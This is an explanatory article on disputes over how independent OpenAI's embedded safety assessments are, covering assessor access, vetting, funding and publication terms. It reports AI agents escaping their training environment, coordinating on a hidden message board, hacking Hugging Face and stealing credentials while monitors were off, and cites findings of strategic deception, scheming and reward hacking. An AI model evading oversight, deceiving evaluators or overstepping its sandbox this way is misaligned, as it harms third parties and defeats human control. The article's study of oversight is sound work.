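# Criticism of the independence of OpenAI's November 2026 external safety assessment

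## What OpenAI announced and who objected

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced that staff of four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would come into the company to assess the safety of its internal models. In this arrangement, called an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work with a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Critics objected to the terms, which give OpenAI a say over which people an assessor sends, which employees they may question and what they may see, and which offer outsiders less than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The dispute is about independence, meaning that the assessed company does not control or influence an assessor's appointment, inquiry, funding or conclusions.

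### Testing from outside, and the Hugging Face incident

Outsiders have tested OpenAI's models since the launch of GPT-4, according to the company's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). From then on, OpenAI gave outside laboratories early checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) so that they could apply their own methods before release. For GPT-5, outside teams tested whether the model could work on its own for long stretches, deceive its overseers, help plan laboratory experiments and attack computer systems. Some of them received versions with fewer safeguards, and others could read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. For gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results. It did not ask them to repeat the experiments, which needed infrastructure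 that few organisations besides the big laboratories have.

External testers sometimes had more than chat access, but they mostly worked remotely and late in development. The AI policy institute GovAI wrote in its September 2026 paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that third parties "have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment". OpenAI acknowledges in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that in many earlier evaluations the tester simply prompted the model as a user would. Apollo Research tested near-final checkpoints of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 and a "representative final checkpoint" of GPT-5.5, according to the list of past work in its *Scheming research*. Such testing did find problems. In May 2025 Apollo Research examined an early version of Claude Opus 4, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and found more strategic deception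 in it than in any frontier model it had studied before.

The argument changed after an incident that Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, has set out in a chronology based partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. In May 2026 models that OpenAI was training learned to exploit their training environment and reach the internet without authorisation. Agents (models that carry out tasks on their own through software) were supposed to be isolated from one another, but from 12 May they exchanged messages on an improvised board. A team at OpenAI noticed the board that month but did not understand its significance. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

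The agents escaped again and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, carrying out more than 17,000 actions there over a weekend. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had been communicating took part. They ran code on the platform's production servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had made the attack public and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. It has also acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

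That last admission explains much of the demand for scrutiny from inside. On 9 July, twelve days before the disclosure, Apollo Research's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol came out with the model. Apollo had found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend) than the comparison models. That finding may well have been right, but it could not have revealed that monitors were not running on some of OpenAI's own evaluations. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model, and that models can often detect when they are being tested.

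Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it was by then preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the dates do support the argument. They don't support the idea that being inside is enough, since OpenAI's employees had access to the message board in May and missed what it meant. An outsider with the same access might or might not have asked a better question about it.

By September the companies backed the idea. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that their leaders proposed to control the pace at which the most advanced AI develops, and to begin by letting embedded evaluators in. Altman made his pledge of "employee-like access" that month. GovAI urged developers to start at once, beginning with how they monitor their internal agents, what security controls and permissions they set for them, and whether the models are aligned, meaning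 they pursue the goals their developers intend. OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wanted outside assessors to work to, including time to fix findings before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* on 22 September. It announced who the assessors would be about eight weeks later.

### The four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the programme as a pilot, with protocols on scope, a secure on-site environment, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Assessors' access varies by evaluation, but OpenAI describes it as "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", a category that includes checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring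 systems and discussions with staff. The word "some" is important because it does not commit OpenAI to sharing all of these resources. The first assessments concern alignment and safeguards while models are in training or in use within the company, which is where the July incident began.

Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming by AI models. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. The team will look for such attempts in training, evaluations and internal use, and assess whether the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

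METR is a research nonprofit known for measuring how long a task AI models can complete on their own. It will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training that rewards a model for successful outputs or actions), including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on an assessment of the monitors.

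Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies the behaviour of AI models and builds open tools for doing so. In this assessment, it focuses less on OpenAI's models than on how well the company's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward through a loophole without doing the task properly. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the team has six weeks, starting in early December.

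Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Its researchers will analyse model internals to help monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says the results are mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help. His description seems fair, because Goodfire's first task is to help OpenAI improve its safety measures, whereas Apollo Research and Transluce will report to the public on whether those measures hold up.

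### The objections

On 18 November, two days after the announcement, Huo Jingnan reported in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that many AI safety researchers considered that the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised. Her main source was Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. Von Arx said that the assessors had "very narrow scopes to their access" and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thought such conversations were important because "they help you find your blind spots." She also pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack, where employees message one another about their work.

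Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, also objected. The company had since fired him and two other safety employees. In a post that NPR quotes, he argued that embedded auditing works only if the auditors have the same access as an employee, and that people "hired to do a specific job" do not. He called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak may hold a grudge over his dismissal, but unlike most other critics, he had seen first-hand what outside investigators need from the company.

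Mowshowitz's response on 28 November was more mixed. He called the four organisations good picks and said people should be happy that the programme existed, since nobody had forced OpenAI to set it up. But he also said that it plainly did not meet Altman's commitment. He objected that OpenAI tied the programme to its promises under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, and left out Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. He hoped that the pilot would lead to the fuller version.

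The dispute concerns three of OpenAI's powers. The company can approve or reject individual members of an assessor's team, a power included in Transluce's published terms. It decides which employees an assessor may question without first involving the company, through an approved list that critics call a whitelist. It also limits which models, systems and records the assessors can examine.

OpenAI has not denied having these powers. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that the company expects "to deepen these relationships over time". The company also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and that it has a process for confirming in a formal statement what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, wrote that the assessors were getting "deep access to some of the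 most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

The two sides disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Transluce itself says the access it negotiated "is not comparable" to employee-level access, and Apollo Research calls its project a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations, with "scoped rules of access". Ahmad can be right that the access goes deeper than outsiders usually had, and Von Arx can be right that it is narrow compared with an employee's. The two sides still disagree about whether that gap spoils the assessment.

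### Four questions about independence

Calling an assessor "independent" doesn't settle that, because it can be free of the company in one respect and tied to it in another. It helps to ask separately who appoints the assessor, who directs the inquiry, who pays, and who controls the report. The parts of its agreement that Transluce has published show how much the answers can differ.

OpenAI selected the four organisations for its pilot. It must also review and approve each member of the Transluce team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These checks are a problem because the company being assessed applies them, though any company would want them for outsiders about to handle unreleased models.

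The agreements differ in how far they let the assessor direct the inquiry, that is, choose the questions and the evidence used to answer them. METR would set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments, within a particular training run and the agreed access. Transluce can ask for more access during its assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, though Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Most of the criticism concerns who directs the inquiry. The approved-employee list and the missing Slack messages both affect where an assessor can look once it suspects something, and following up a suspicion tends to require evidence that the agreement didn't anticipate.

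The objections so far are less about money. OpenAI says that under the older arrangements it offered compensation to all its outside assessors, that some declined it, and that no payment ever depended on the results. Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Korbak's complaint about auditors "hired to do a specific job" makes more sense as a point about who sets the task than about fees, since an unpaid assessor can also have a narrow brief.

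The assessors have more control over their report than they would have had under the sample contract terms that OpenAI released in 2025. Those terms required outside testers to submit their publications for written approval and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Transluce now has the right to decide what its report says and concludes, though OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential material before publication. The full text will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. A version of the restriction on unreleased models remains, because Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, the kind that broke into Hugging Face.

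## What was promised, and what an independent assessment requires

Critics judge OpenAI's terms against what Altman promised in September and what evaluators and researchers proposed over the following weeks. The promise and the proposals were responses to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

### The pledges of 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage if it was no better aligned. His plan began with embedded evaluators, because any later agreement to slow down would need someone inside the companies to check that they kept it. He proposed that every leading company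 give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. He cited the precedent of banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees.

Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for its rivals. Evaluators would work inside the company permanently, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). They would see what its own risk-assessment teams see, and Anthropic would have no editorial control over what they published.

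On the same day, Altman pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" (the words NPR quotes) to OpenAI's internal systems. Mowshowitz reads this as the same promise Anthropic had just made. GovAI, however, says that both chief executives committed to embedded assessments but only Amodei committed to an ongoing arrangement. If GovAI is right, a six-week or four-month assessment doesn't by itself break Altman's promise, though narrow access might.

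The phrase "employee-like" also doesn't specify which employee. A recruiter and an alignment researcher at the same company can open very different files. Anthropic addressed this by naming its risk-assessment teams as the comparison, but Altman's phrase doesn't include one. His promise still has some content, because almost any employee can message colleagues with questions without involving a company contact first.

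By then both companies had some experience of outsiders working on their premises, as GovAI describes. In March one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they left a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Korbak may be right that Altman's pledge was an overpromise, but Altman made it only weeks after this investigation, when OpenAI had recent evidence of what outsiders would need.

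### Anthropic's arrangement in practice

Anthropic took about a month to act on its commitment. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six team members company equipment and a workspace. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, describes their access to tools and systems as almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. This is slightly less than Amodei promised, but because the comparison is with a particular group of employees, an outsider can ask what access that group has that METR's team lacks.

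Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. The Accenture partnership is the largest of these financially. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment.

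Stanciuc pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic is paying Accenture, though it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. In its October update, Anthropic lists independence among the things an evaluator needs, and says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm of Accenture's size may not depend on one client, but its contract is still not a good example of independence.

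The first substantial test of the METR arrangement came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to tell readers that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

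Boero, in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), emphasised that the company has no veto over METR's conclusions, and this seems to hold in practice. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a conclusion that a company with editorial control might well have softened. The redactions still matter a great deal because much of the hidden evidence, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations, so readers often cannot judge whether they would have reached the same conclusions. Anthropic's arrangement is therefore a good benchmark for access but a much weaker one for publication.

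### The standards that others proposed

Within ten days of the pledges, three more documents set out how embedded assessments should work. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, published a letter of conditions. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The Forum's members include METR and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, whose founder, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI. GovAI's paper, by Jacob Charnock and seven co-authors, followed on 21 September, and OpenAI published its own document the next day.

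GovAI's paper, the most detailed, divides the design of an assessment into seven questions: what evaluators may examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they assess, what terms govern the work, how they disclose their findings, and to whom they take serious concerns. For several of these, it lays out options from weak to strong. Disclosure, for example, can range from publishing nothing about the review, to stating that it took place, to publishing a summary, to publishing a detailed report.

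GovAI recommends that evaluators have the same access to infrastructure, personnel and documents as employees who carry out similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. It suggests ways for evaluators to contact staff, such as interviews, meetings and the company's messaging channels. If evaluators ask for more, the company should either provide it or give them a specific reason for refusing. The company would therefore have to justify withholding a document, whereas usually the evaluator has to justify requesting it, which is difficult without knowing what the document contains. The Forum similarly asked for access to the systems, data, tools and spaces that an internal assessor can use.

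GovAI wants evaluators to be present continuously, so that they can follow changes, look into new concerns and test whether a fix still works months later. It also says serious incidents or material changes should prompt extra investigations. Where a company can't yet manage continuous assessment, GovAI accepts periodic reviews of flexible length as an interim measure, but doesn't treat them as equivalent. Models and the procedures around them change fast, so a review completed in January may describe a monitoring system that the company has replaced by March.

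The paper also leaves the company some control. Evaluators inside an office will come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident. GovAI therefore suggests that companies might vet evaluators, supervise them, keep them physically apart from unrelated work, limit what they take away, and require cooling-off periods during which an evaluator's staff may not join a specified company. It wants the parties to agree the terms in advance, including the evaluators' independence and legal protection. OpenAI can therefore screen the people who come in without being at odds with GovAI, as long as it does so for security and not to avoid an awkward investigator.

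GovAI recommends publishing a detailed report at least once a quarter, with the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the company has yet to address. The company would see the report first and have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction was material to its conclusions. Anthropic's right to redact *any* non-public information looks much wider, although METR's right to flag redactions closely matches the recommendation.

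GovAI also thinks a senior employee responsible for safety should be formally accountable for reviewing the findings, and that the company should publish which recommendations it plans to adopt and how. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body and, if that failed, to a government body. The Forum asked for unhampered access to the board and protection against retaliation. It also wanted each company to use evaluators with different perspectives and specialities, so that important problems would be less likely to go unnoticed if one evaluator was overstretched or friendly to the company.

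Constantin explains that OpenAI's document, written by Lama Ahmad, instead rests on two definitions. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that bears on its safety and that evidence can test. A safety case gathers such claims into a structured argument that the company adequately manages the risks of some activity. The first of the document's four areas is independent assessment of these safety cases, from training to public release. Assessors would ask whether the evidence is sound, whether OpenAI's teams kept to the conditions they had set themselves, and whether training rewards deception or getting around restrictions.

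To test safeguards, OpenAI offers "grey box access", which in software testing means partial knowledge of how a system works inside. Assessors would use it to check whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round them) and stop models from helping people with dangerous cyber or biological work. OpenAI also wants authorised tests of how agents behave around access controls and sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them. Developers get time to fix findings and may request redactions. The document describes access by its purpose, which is to let assessors challenge OpenAI's assumptions, "identify risks we may have missed" and reach their own conclusions.

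The table puts GovAI's recommendations beside the Forum's conditions, the two chief executives' pledges and OpenAI's September document.

| Question | GovAI's recommendation | Other standards from September |
|---|---|---|
| What may assessors examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment | Amodei: safety practices, incidents, finished models and training processes. OpenAI: four areas, including safety cases and safeguards |
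| How do they gather information? | Through the same infrastructure, staff and documents as comparable employees, with reasons for any refusal | Forum: the same systems, data, tools and spaces as an internal assessor. Amodei and Altman: "employee-like access" |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously, with periodic reviews of flexible length as an interim measure | Amodei: an ongoing presence |
| When do they assess? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or material changes | OpenAI: earlier in development than before |
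| What terms govern the work? | Terms agreed in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection | Forum: no coercion or retaliation, and several evaluators with different specialities |
| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least quarterly, under the evaluator's editorial control, with narrow redactions | Forum: freedom to publish. Anthropic: no editorial control by the company. OpenAI: time to fix findings, and redactions on request |
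| Who hears serious concerns? | An accountable senior employee, then the board or another oversight body, and eventually government | Forum: unhampered access to the board |

### Whether OpenAI went back on the pledge

OpenAI's November announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, says that assessors receive access "based on what each evaluation needs", which is a different principle from employee-like access. An employee's permissions come with the job, and she can use them to follow up something nobody planned for, whereas an assessor in the pilot gets permissions for a question that both sides settled beforehand. The assessors' own descriptions suggest that this difference isn't small, as it would be if the questions were broad and OpenAI readily added permissions. Von Arx told NPR to imagine an employee working under the same restrictions. She was making a debating point, but it works without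 any special theory of auditing because most people know roughly what an employee can do at work.

OpenAI defends the assessment as a first phase, and this defence has some merit. Anthropic also began small, with one METR employee for three weeks, before it gave six people wide access seven months later. A company that has never had four outside organisations in its offices at once may want to learn before it opens more systems. OpenAI has also done well on one of the Forum's conditions, since its assessors bring quite different specialities. But OpenAI had already begun small before the pledge, with the six-day investigation in the summer, so the pilot is not really its first step. Lack of time doesn't explain the difference between the two companies' programmes either, since OpenAI announced its programme 65 days after Altman made the promise, whereas Anthropic needed 33 to begin giving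 METR broader access.

The company also says the pilot meets its commitments under the White House Accord. That may be true, but it doesn't help much. According to Anthropic's summary, the Accord has companies partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, and a company could do that while showing them far less than an employee sees.

The pilot corresponds fairly closely to the document that OpenAI published on 22 September. Ahmad had written that she expected several assessors to take different parts of a safety case according to their expertise, and the November programme divides the work this way. Apollo Research, for instance, will test four claims, the first of which is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert control. So if OpenAI did retreat, it probably began within ten days of the pledge, when it started to describe access in terms of claims to be tested.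 This needn't have been cynical. Apollo Research independently proposed that assessors verify or falsify developers' safety claims, and a definite claim is one that an assessor can show to be wrong. The weakness of this approach shows in the Hugging Face incident, which involved monitors that were not running and a message board that nobody understood. An assessor might have found either problem while testing a claim about monitoring, but only if someone had thought to make that claim.

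On the evidence so far, OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised. It is less clear whether the company has given up on the pledge. Even Mowshowitz says only that OpenAI appears to be walking it back. The best evidence will be the terms of the next round, particularly whether OpenAI names a group of employees whose access the assessors should match.

### The reply that no standards exist

OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. Anthropic had said nearly the same two months earlier, writing that there were as yet "no standards for what information embedded evaluators should have access to". Both were right if "standards" means agreed rules that a company must follow, since none of the September proposals is binding. GovAI calls its recommendations a starting point, and Apollo Research calls its own principles "a minimal starting point rather than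 a complete framework". Some of the drafters also had a stake in the outcome, since METR belongs to the Forum and both METR and Apollo Research later became OpenAI's assessors.

Cotra (2026) makes a more serious version of the reply in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She worries that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse". She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Companies also don't usually make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. If she is right, an assessor with perfect access might still be unable to tell how dangerous a model is.

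This is a good reason to be modest about what any assessment will prove, but not to restrict access. Nobody needs a settled science of AI risk to decide whether an assessor may read a log or question an engineer. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if people have to rely on opaque judgment, so the lack of standards is a reason to show outsiders more.

The September documents also agree more than OpenAI implied in its reply, at least about access. The Forum compares evaluators with a company's internal assessors, GovAI with employees who do similar risk assessments or with senior alignment researchers, and Anthropic with its own risk-assessment teams, which are nearly the same groups of people. They agree less about publication, where GovAI proposes a narrow right to redact and Anthropic a broad one. OpenAI could fairly say that nobody has settled how much confidential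 evidence a public report should contain, but it would be harder to say the same about whether assessors should have the access of a comparable employee.

OpenAI has also been writing its own standards. Its May 2026 playbook was meant to inform what the company called emerging standards for third-party evaluations. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the playbook covers what such evaluations should disclose, including the system tested, the tools available to it, the methods used to draw out its abilities and the checks on the results. It mostly sets rules for reporting a test and gives little guidance on working inside a company. The September principles cover such work, but OpenAI chose them itself. OpenAI can reasonably say that the industry has no common standard, but critics can still ask whether the pilot lets assessors find the risks that OpenAI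 "may have missed".

No industry standard is needed to check whether Altman kept his promise, because he supplied the comparison himself when he said "employee-like". Anthropic also noted the lack of standards on 18 September, and less than a month later METR's staff were working in Anthropic's offices with almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk team.

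## Who chooses the assessors, approves their staff and pays them

### How OpenAI chose the four organisations

OpenAI picked the four organisations itself, and it already knew most of them well. By December 2024, Apollo Research (2024) counted OpenAI among its partners, along with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Apollo's announcement of the pilot, the two have since jointly tested training meant to prevent scheming and studied how models behave when they are aware of oversight. METR measured how long a task GPT-5 could complete, helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and more recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI had also reportedly considered buying Goodfire.

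Previous work with OpenAI is a sensible reason to choose an assessor. Few organisations know how to search a training run for signs of deception, and OpenAI has seen how these four handle confidential material. OpenAI doesn't seem to have sought lenient assessors, since even Mowshowitz, who thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's promise, approves of all four.

But an assessor with a long relationship also has something to lose. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the prospect of future access can shape an evaluation, and that the field's existing rules on independence can't prevent it. Transluce is in roughly this position. It and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with "broader and deeper embedded access", but they haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore probably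 be negotiating its next round of access while it writes up the pilot. That could affect how bluntly it states its criticisms, even if nobody at OpenAI threatens anything.

So far this hasn't kept Apollo Research quiet. On 4 December, less than three weeks after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had publicly complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Complaining about access is probably easier than publishing a damaging finding, because the complaint might win the assessor more access. Still, an organisation that cared only about being invited back would have waited until the pilot was over.

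### How individual assessors win approval

Under Transluce's published terms, OpenAI "must review and approve" the embedded staff before the pilot starts, and can screen for "issues related to security, confidentiality, and conflicts of interest".

The first sentence makes OpenAI's approval a condition of entry, and the second names three reasons for checking somebody. The terms don't limit OpenAI to those reasons when it withholds approval, or require it to explain a refusal. It is more natural to read the three reasons as the only ones allowed, because there would be little point in listing them if any reason would do. But if the two sides disagreed about a particular person, OpenAI could point to the first sentence, which is broader.

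Transluce has also committed to report publicly if OpenAI declines a request for more access, but not if OpenAI turns down one of Transluce's staff. It may well be able to contest such a refusal and mention it afterwards, since it can take disagreements about "other conditions" to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, and it plans to document the conditions it worked under. Apollo Research has a right to explain publicly "the conditions and limitations of its work", which would seem to include the refusal of a team member.

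A report could reasonably leave out details about individuals, because someone who fails a security check may not want it known and OpenAI may have learned something about them that it can't repeat. The report could still state how many people the assessor proposed, how many OpenAI refused, and on which of the three grounds.

### The case against a company veto, and the case for vetting

A company that can reject individual assessors can keep out the people most likely to embarrass it, without any obvious abuse. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describes their work as safety employees at OpenAI, which fired all three in the autumn. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research in 2023, worked on alignment evaluations at OpenAI, and took part in the Hugging Face investigation. If Apollo rehired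 him and proposed him for its team, OpenAI could refuse him for a conflict of interest, since he is in a dispute with the company, and many fair-minded people would agree. The refusal would also keep out an unusually well-informed critic, and outsiders could not tell whether the conflict of interest or the wish to avoid criticism had mattered more.

The veto can also affect who is proposed, even if OpenAI never uses it. Transluce has only six weeks inside OpenAI, and a dispute over one researcher could take up some of that time, so the easy course is to propose people OpenAI will approve. A researcher who has publicly attacked OpenAI might never be proposed, and there would be no refusal to record. This is a guess, and none of the assessors has reported doing it. Even if OpenAI approved every researcher proposed, that would be weak evidence that the veto had no effect.

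The main argument for letting OpenAI vet assessors is that it protects secrets. Assessors will work with unreleased models, and some will also see training records that a rival or a foreign intelligence service would want. Even GovAI, which wants much wider access than OpenAI is offering, accepts vetting for this reason. It would be odd to expect a company to give outsiders access to its most sensitive systems without letting it check who they are.

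The credibility of the organisations also helps. An assessor's methods and conclusions belong to the whole team, so OpenAI can't make a report friendlier by removing one sceptic, provided that the others are competent and honest. Apollo is sending six people, so OpenAI would have to refuse several of them to change the character of the group, and Apollo would surely notice. The protection is weaker where only one or two people at an organisation have the relevant expertise.

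There are strong reasons to vet the assessor's staff, but they justify only a limited power to refuse people. A security check is meant to establish whether a person might leak or steal something, and it can be done by someone other than the managers whose work she will assess. A general veto lets the company refuse her because of her opinions or her reputation for being difficult. OpenAI could separate the two by stating that it will refuse people only on its three grounds, giving the assessor a written reason for each refusal, and letting the Safety and Security Committee hear appeals. It could still refuse anyone who was a real security risk.

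Nuclear inspection has a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a United Nations body, checks that governments don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Under its usual safeguards agreements, a country may object to individual inspectors, and the agency then has to propose others. In September 2023 Iran used its right under the agreement to withdraw its acceptance of several inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said this removed about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors for Iran.

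Two safeguards in that system are worth copying. The agency can publicly protest against refusals, as Grossi did, and can refer repeated refusals that impede inspections to its board of governors. The two cases differ in other ways. A government is much harder to overrule than a company, and the agency has a large permanent staff to draw replacements from. Transluce is a small nonprofit, so losing one expert could hurt it more.

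### Who pays, and who might buy whom

Transluce has the clearest financial position of the four because it takes no fee. METR's general policy has been to refuse payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. These benefits matter less than a salary, but running large models is expensive, and an assessor could do very little without such support.

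OpenAI's older arrangements were more commercial. In its 2025 account of external testing, OpenAI said compensation could be direct payment, subsidised use of its models, or both. It offered this so that assessors would be well funded. In the sample contracts published with this account, OpenAI calls the outside tester the "Supplier", which is ordinary contract language but fits Korbak's complaint about people hired for a particular job.

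Banning payment by companies would also create problems. In its December 2024 update, Apollo Research said that it was still looking for recurring seven-figure commitments from philanthropists and that fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time. Assessors that refuse the industry's money need other funders, who may have interests of their own. Bak-Coleman argues that many evaluation groups depend on billionaires and foundations with ties to AI companies, and that the field's rules let donors hold undisclosed stakes in those companies. Such conflicts could also work against OpenAI, since a donor with shares in a rival might welcome a harsh report.

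Goodfire has more complicated commercial ties, with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Mowshowitz relays a report by the technology publication The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic took part in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. He adds that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. It is also uncertain whether Anthropic still holds its stake.

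The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour. People who turn down billions are unlikely to slant a finding for a consulting fee. But a company that has considered one offer may consider another, and Goodfire's investors, who would share in the proceeds of a sale, have a reason to want good relations with a possible buyer. If Anthropic is still an investor, a rival of OpenAI also has a financial interest in the assessor. These two ties could bias the findings in different directions, but they don't therefore cancel out, and a reader would want to know about both.

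These ties matter less if Goodfire is doing something close to contract work for OpenAI, as Mowshowitz suggests. Such work is legitimate and may make OpenAI's models safer sooner than a critical report would. The problem is that OpenAI announced Goodfire alongside Apollo, METR and Transluce as if all four were doing the same thing. OpenAI could avoid most of this criticism by calling Goodfire a safety contractor.

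### Conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods

OpenAI screens assessors for conflicts of interest, but it can't be relied on to catch conflicts that bias an assessor in its favor. The company has good reason to look for a researcher's ties to Anthropic or Google. It has much less reason to object to a researcher who hopes to work at OpenAI next year, although she may go easy on the company.

Somebody else therefore has to look for those conflicts. Transluce will document the conditions of its assessment using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman thinks the standard has many gaps. Its question on employment is whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator who left the company last month, recently finished a consulting job there, or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually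 ask about the recent past as well. *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

Bak-Coleman gives examples involving two of OpenAI's assessors:

- One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, was in talks with Anthropic about a job, while the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment.
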